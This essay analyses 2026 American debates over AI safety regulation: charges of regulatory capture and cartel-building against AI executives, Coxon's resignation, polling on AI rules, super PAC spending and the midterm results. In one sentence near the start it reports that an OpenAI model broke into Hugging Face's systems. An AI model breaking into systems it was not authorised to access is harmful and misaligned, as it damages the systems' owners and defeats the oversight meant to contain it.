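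In June, two former White House advisers, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, called for independent audits of AI developers' safety claims. *The Federal AI Moat*, in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, called this regulatory capture on Anthropic's behalf. Ball had criticised SB 1047 and its backers in 2024, so even a past opponent of AI safety rules could face this charge after proposing such rules.

In July, after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Altman changed his tone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the industry might have to pace AI development. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to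 slow AI down. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists the criticisms that followed, including regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China. The first two are about the signatories' motives and the third is about their judgment.

In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks' podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this hubristic and repeated the charge of regulatory capture, according to Fortune (2026).

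Amodei replied on X by describing what the rules would do. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He wanted stricter tests for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones, and said that pacing would slow the leaders while letting smaller rivals catch up. If people judge a rule by what its sponsor stands to gain, arguing that the sponsor would lose is the right kind of defence. But voters would have to trust Amodei or study the proposals themselves, and critics predicted the opposite effect on small companies.

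By then, Baker had thanked another poster for "setting the record straight" about the remark. He added that serious people in Silicon Valley still believed some version of it because it fit Amodei's public messaging. Correcting a false detail may do little good if the audience already finds the accusation plausible.

### Coxon's resignation and the "cartel"

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026). Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and added that this was "not a marketing stunt". His post had over 115 million views by the next day.

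Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He said this left him with nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. Giving up money is similar to what helped the climate researchers who cut their carbon footprints. But Coxon lost his shares because he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and The Dossier used his "remarkably short stint" there to belittle him.

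Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) summarises his plan as outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the leading companies, and international cooperation. Altman and Elon Musk also called for stronger safeguards. An observer who sees three competitors agree that their industry is dangerous could conclude that the danger is real or that the three are colluding.

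The Dossier accused Amodei and his allies of collusion, saying they were "gunning for the creation of an AI cartel", meaning a group of companies that agree to restrict competition, and wanted complete control over the technology. It also called them "nefarious" and "authoritarian", which implies ill will as well as greed. The Dossier treats the advocates' agreement as evidence against them, as conspiracy theories do.

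On 14 September, President Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". The word implies deliberate deception but doesn't identify a deceiver or a motive. Trump's other objection, that slowing down would help China, is about the policy rather than its supporters' motives. According to Social Europe, Chinese officials also questioned motives, portraying Amodei's plan as an American attempt to hold China back.

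Conservative commentators alleged motives that Trump had not mentioned. A column in Townhall (2026) praised his remark and accused Musk of "anticompetitive regulatory capture". According to The Dossier, Vice President JD Vance said the campaign might be a "Trojan horse" to protect the biggest companies, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the campaign's warnings "made up". In the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". The article is more careful, and at one point sets his motives aside to discuss the effects of restricting open-source AI.

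The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports AI safety measures, replied that the companies discourage employees from talking publicly about extinction, which would be odd if such talk were a marketing plan. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that companies orchestrate every warning, but a company might still want to control who gives the warnings and when. Outsiders also can't easily verify the informal pressure he describes.

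### Opinion before and after

The clearest trend comes from YouGov's survey on industry regulation, which repeats the same question. In August 2025, two months before Sacks' post, 50% of Americans wanted AI to be "much more regulated". In March 2026, 59% did, and another 20% wanted it somewhat more regulated (YouGov, *Industry Regulation*, 2026). Only 5% wanted less regulation. AI ranked first among the 45 industries in the survey, well ahead of cryptocurrency, which 44% wanted much more regulated.

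Each participant rated only some of the industries, so the March figure for AI comes from 683 people. If the August figure came from a similar number, the nine-point rise has a margin of error of about seven points. Support for much more regulation therefore probably rose in the months after Sacks' first accusation, though perhaps only slightly. YouGov doesn't appear to have published a later wave, so the data don't cover the events of September.

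Two Fox News polls also found high support for caution before September. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025) found that about eight in ten registered voters preferred careful AI development to rapid development. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (May 2026) found that 80% thought regulation should put protecting the public before promoting innovation. Because the questions differed, the similar results don't prove that opinion was stable.

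Comparing different pollsters' results can be very misleading. Newsmax (2026) reports an April Politico poll in which 44% of Americans said AI was developing too quickly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% said it was moving too fast in a May poll for *The Economist*. Most of that 27-point gap probably comes from differences in the questions and answer options. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a figure of 64% from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. That is seven points lower than in the May poll but 20 points higher than in the April poll, so whether concern appears to have fallen or risen over the summer and the September dispute depends on which earlier poll is used.

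Politico ran its next poll from 13 to 15 September, days after Coxon resigned. Of the 2,064 participants, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue unabated and 22% didn't know (Blaze News, 2026). About 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A pause is a much stronger measure than a requirement to test models, so the poll probably understates support for milder rules.

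CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll taken between 16 and 18 September, reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This doesn't contradict Politico's result, because a person who would rather pause than continue at full speed may prefer slowing down to either.

Support for slowing AI was therefore widespread when the accusations peaked. That counts against their having caused a general collapse in support, but a drop of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed in these figures.

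### Whether Trump's supporters followed him

The students in Cohen's study changed their view of a welfare policy when they learned their party's position on it. If Republicans reacted to Trump in the same way, their support for slowing or regulating AI should have fallen after mid-September, and the gap between the parties should have widened.

| Poll in 2026 | View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
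|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March, by party | AI should be much more regulated | 69% | 57% | 12 points |
| YouGov, March, by 2024 vote | AI should be much more regulated | 72% | 51% | 21 points |
| Fox News, May, by party | Protecting the public comes before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| Politico, September, by 2024 vote | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| AP-NORC, published in October, by party | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |

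The two closest available before-and-after comparisons of party gaps give opposite results. The gap between Harris and Trump voters was smaller in September than in March, while the gap between Democrats and Republicans was larger in October than in March or May. The questions differed, so neither comparison shows that anyone changed their mind.

Politico's poll was also too early to capture much of Trump's influence. He made the "hoax" remark on the second day of the three-day poll, so some people had answered before he spoke, and many others wouldn't yet have heard about it. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted AI development to continue. If Trump voters made up a third of the sample, that four-point lead has a margin of error of about seven points, so they may have been evenly split.

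CBS News reports that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship. On firearms, by contrast, YouGov found that 66% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans wanted much more regulation, a gap of 47 points. The gap on AI was far smaller in March, so the parties could still move much further apart if their leaders keep disagreeing.

Even if Republicans turned against slowing AI, they may not have been reacting to accusations about motives. In the May Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted America to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Amodei's plan included international cooperation, so many Republicans had a reason to dislike the plan before anyone called it a cartel.

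Trump may also have been a poor messenger for the accusation. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. People who disapprove of how a president is handling an issue are unlikely to believe him when he calls warnings about it a hoax, though his strongest supporters may believe him more readily than they would a newspaper columnist.

### Accusations against the industry

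Supporters of AI rules also attacked their opponents' motives, and their main evidence was campaign money. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state rules, is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, a rival group that wants more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

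Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores said the group wanted "unbridled control over the American worker", as well as over children and the environment. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, judged that the attack had helped Bores's campaign. Bores was far from the lead in a crowded field at the time, and the attack gave him publicity and an opponent many Democrats disliked.

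The network's advertisements did not always discuss AI. One of the first two supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, by calling him a "Trump conservative" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). It never mentioned AI directly, only the promotion of investment in American technology to beat China. The other targeted Bores. When announcing the two, Leading the Future (2025) said Congress needed leaders "who don't play ideological games" with the economy and national security. With that phrase, the group questioned its opponents' seriousness but didn't accuse them of seeking money or power.

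By the time Scripps News examined its spending, the network had paid for television advertisements, text messages and leaflets in 36 races for the House and Senate. It is unclear how many of these messages accused anyone of bad motives. An advertisement like Gober's could help elect an opponent of AI rules without changing any voter's opinion of the rules or of the people who want them.

In Politico's April poll, only 9% of Americans had heard of the funding network Leading the Future, while 48% had heard of the National Rifle Association. In the same poll, two thirds backed lawmakers who either imposed strict AI rules or set broad principles for overseeing AI. At that point, accusations about the network's motives couldn't have affected many people unless they also explained what the network was.

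In October, the pollster Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that supports strong AI rules, published a survey of over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. According to Common Dreams (2026), about 85% were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending to influence the midterm elections. About three quarters, including roughly three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received funding from super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives.

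Those answers probably overstate the effect on votes. Respondents learned about the money from the question and had nothing else to weigh against it, whereas a real voter may never hear of it and may care much more about the candidate's party. The sponsor also wanted candidates to refuse such money.

The finding could hurt both sides. Anthropic is an AI company too, so a candidate who wants strict rules and gets help from Public First has the same problem as one who gets help from Leading the Future. Both networks represent parts of the AI industry with commercial interests at stake (HR NEWS, 2026). A voter who learns this could distrust the candidate's support for AI rules, or ignore the money because both sides receive it.

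### The midterm elections

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June. With 85% of the votes counted, he had 35% and the winner, Micah Lasher, had 39.1%. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against Bores, but Public First's network spent more than that supporting him, and Lasher had the backing of the governor, the retiring congressman and a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg. The spending against Bores could have decided such a close race, or it could have helped him by letting him run against the AI industry. Either way, the result doesn't show that Manhattan Democrats opposed AI safety rules.

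Democrats won the general election decisively on 3 November. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, the Public First network spent over $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. The Leading the Future network spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two of its races still undecided.

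Leading the Future had a higher success rate mostly because many of its chosen candidates had safe seats. It did badly in its riskier races, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its most striking loss was in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost her seat. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* also reports that several Republicans backed by Public First lost, which suggests that party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI.

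Both networks had largely withdrawn by then. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, according to HR NEWS's summary of an analysis by The Intercept. Most voters in November would therefore have seen few of their advertisements.

Many Democrats campaigned partly on accusations against the industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates in several states who won after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres or on regulating AI. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, said afterwards that Congress must protect people from "AI billionaires".

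According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Democrats could have won the same races without mentioning AI, so we can't conclude from their wins that attacks on the industry worked while attacks on safety advocates failed.

Survey results differ on how much AI mattered to voters. In exit polls, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their decision. But in September, after concern about AI had jumped, it ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues in data from the pollster David Shor, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. The exit poll question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons such as their electricity bills, and people can easily call an issue a major factor when asked about it directly.

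### Why rising support doesn't refute the claim

Support for AI rules stayed high, and may have risen, while prominent people were calling their advocates frauds. But during the same months, the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and warnings from the heads of competing AI companies gave people new reasons to want rules, so support may have been even higher without the accusations.

As a hypothetical example, if these events raised support for a rule by ten points and the accusations lowered it by three, polls would show a rise of seven points. The accusations would appear harmless, even though the three lost points could matter in a close vote. The polls are consistent with the accusations having lowered support, had no effect, or raised it by making people more suspicious of AI companies.

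YouGov's trend avoids part of this problem because it ended in March, before the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings. But worry about AI was already growing before most of the accusations. In the December Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. More people may have wanted rules simply because worry kept growing.

The accusations may also have reached too few people to change national polls measurably. Most Americans never heard of the climate emails, and accusations against AI advocates mostly appeared on X, in podcasts and in political commentary. If 20% of the public heard an accusation and support fell by five points among them, national support would fall by one point. The change between two polls of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so a one-point drop would be too small to detect.

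The timing of the accusations also makes their effect hard to judge. Opponents have more reason to attack advocates who are winning, and The Dossier presented its accusations as a response to the campaign for pacing AI. If growing support provokes accusations, the two will rise together even if every accusation reduces support somewhat.

Comparing the United States with Britain could help separate these effects. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing concern in Britain after a week of warnings about AI. If pollsters had asked identical questions in both countries before and after September, they could have compared Americans with Britons, who had heard the warnings but probably fewer of the accusations. Even then, other differences between the countries could explain the result.

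The campaign advertisements offer another possible comparison because they ran in some districts and not in others. Researchers could look for places where an advertisement accused safety advocates of bad motives, then compare support for AI rules there with support in similar places where it didn't run. They would have to account for how the super PACs chose where to spend, since a group that picks districts where voters already tend to agree with it will seem more persuasive than it is.
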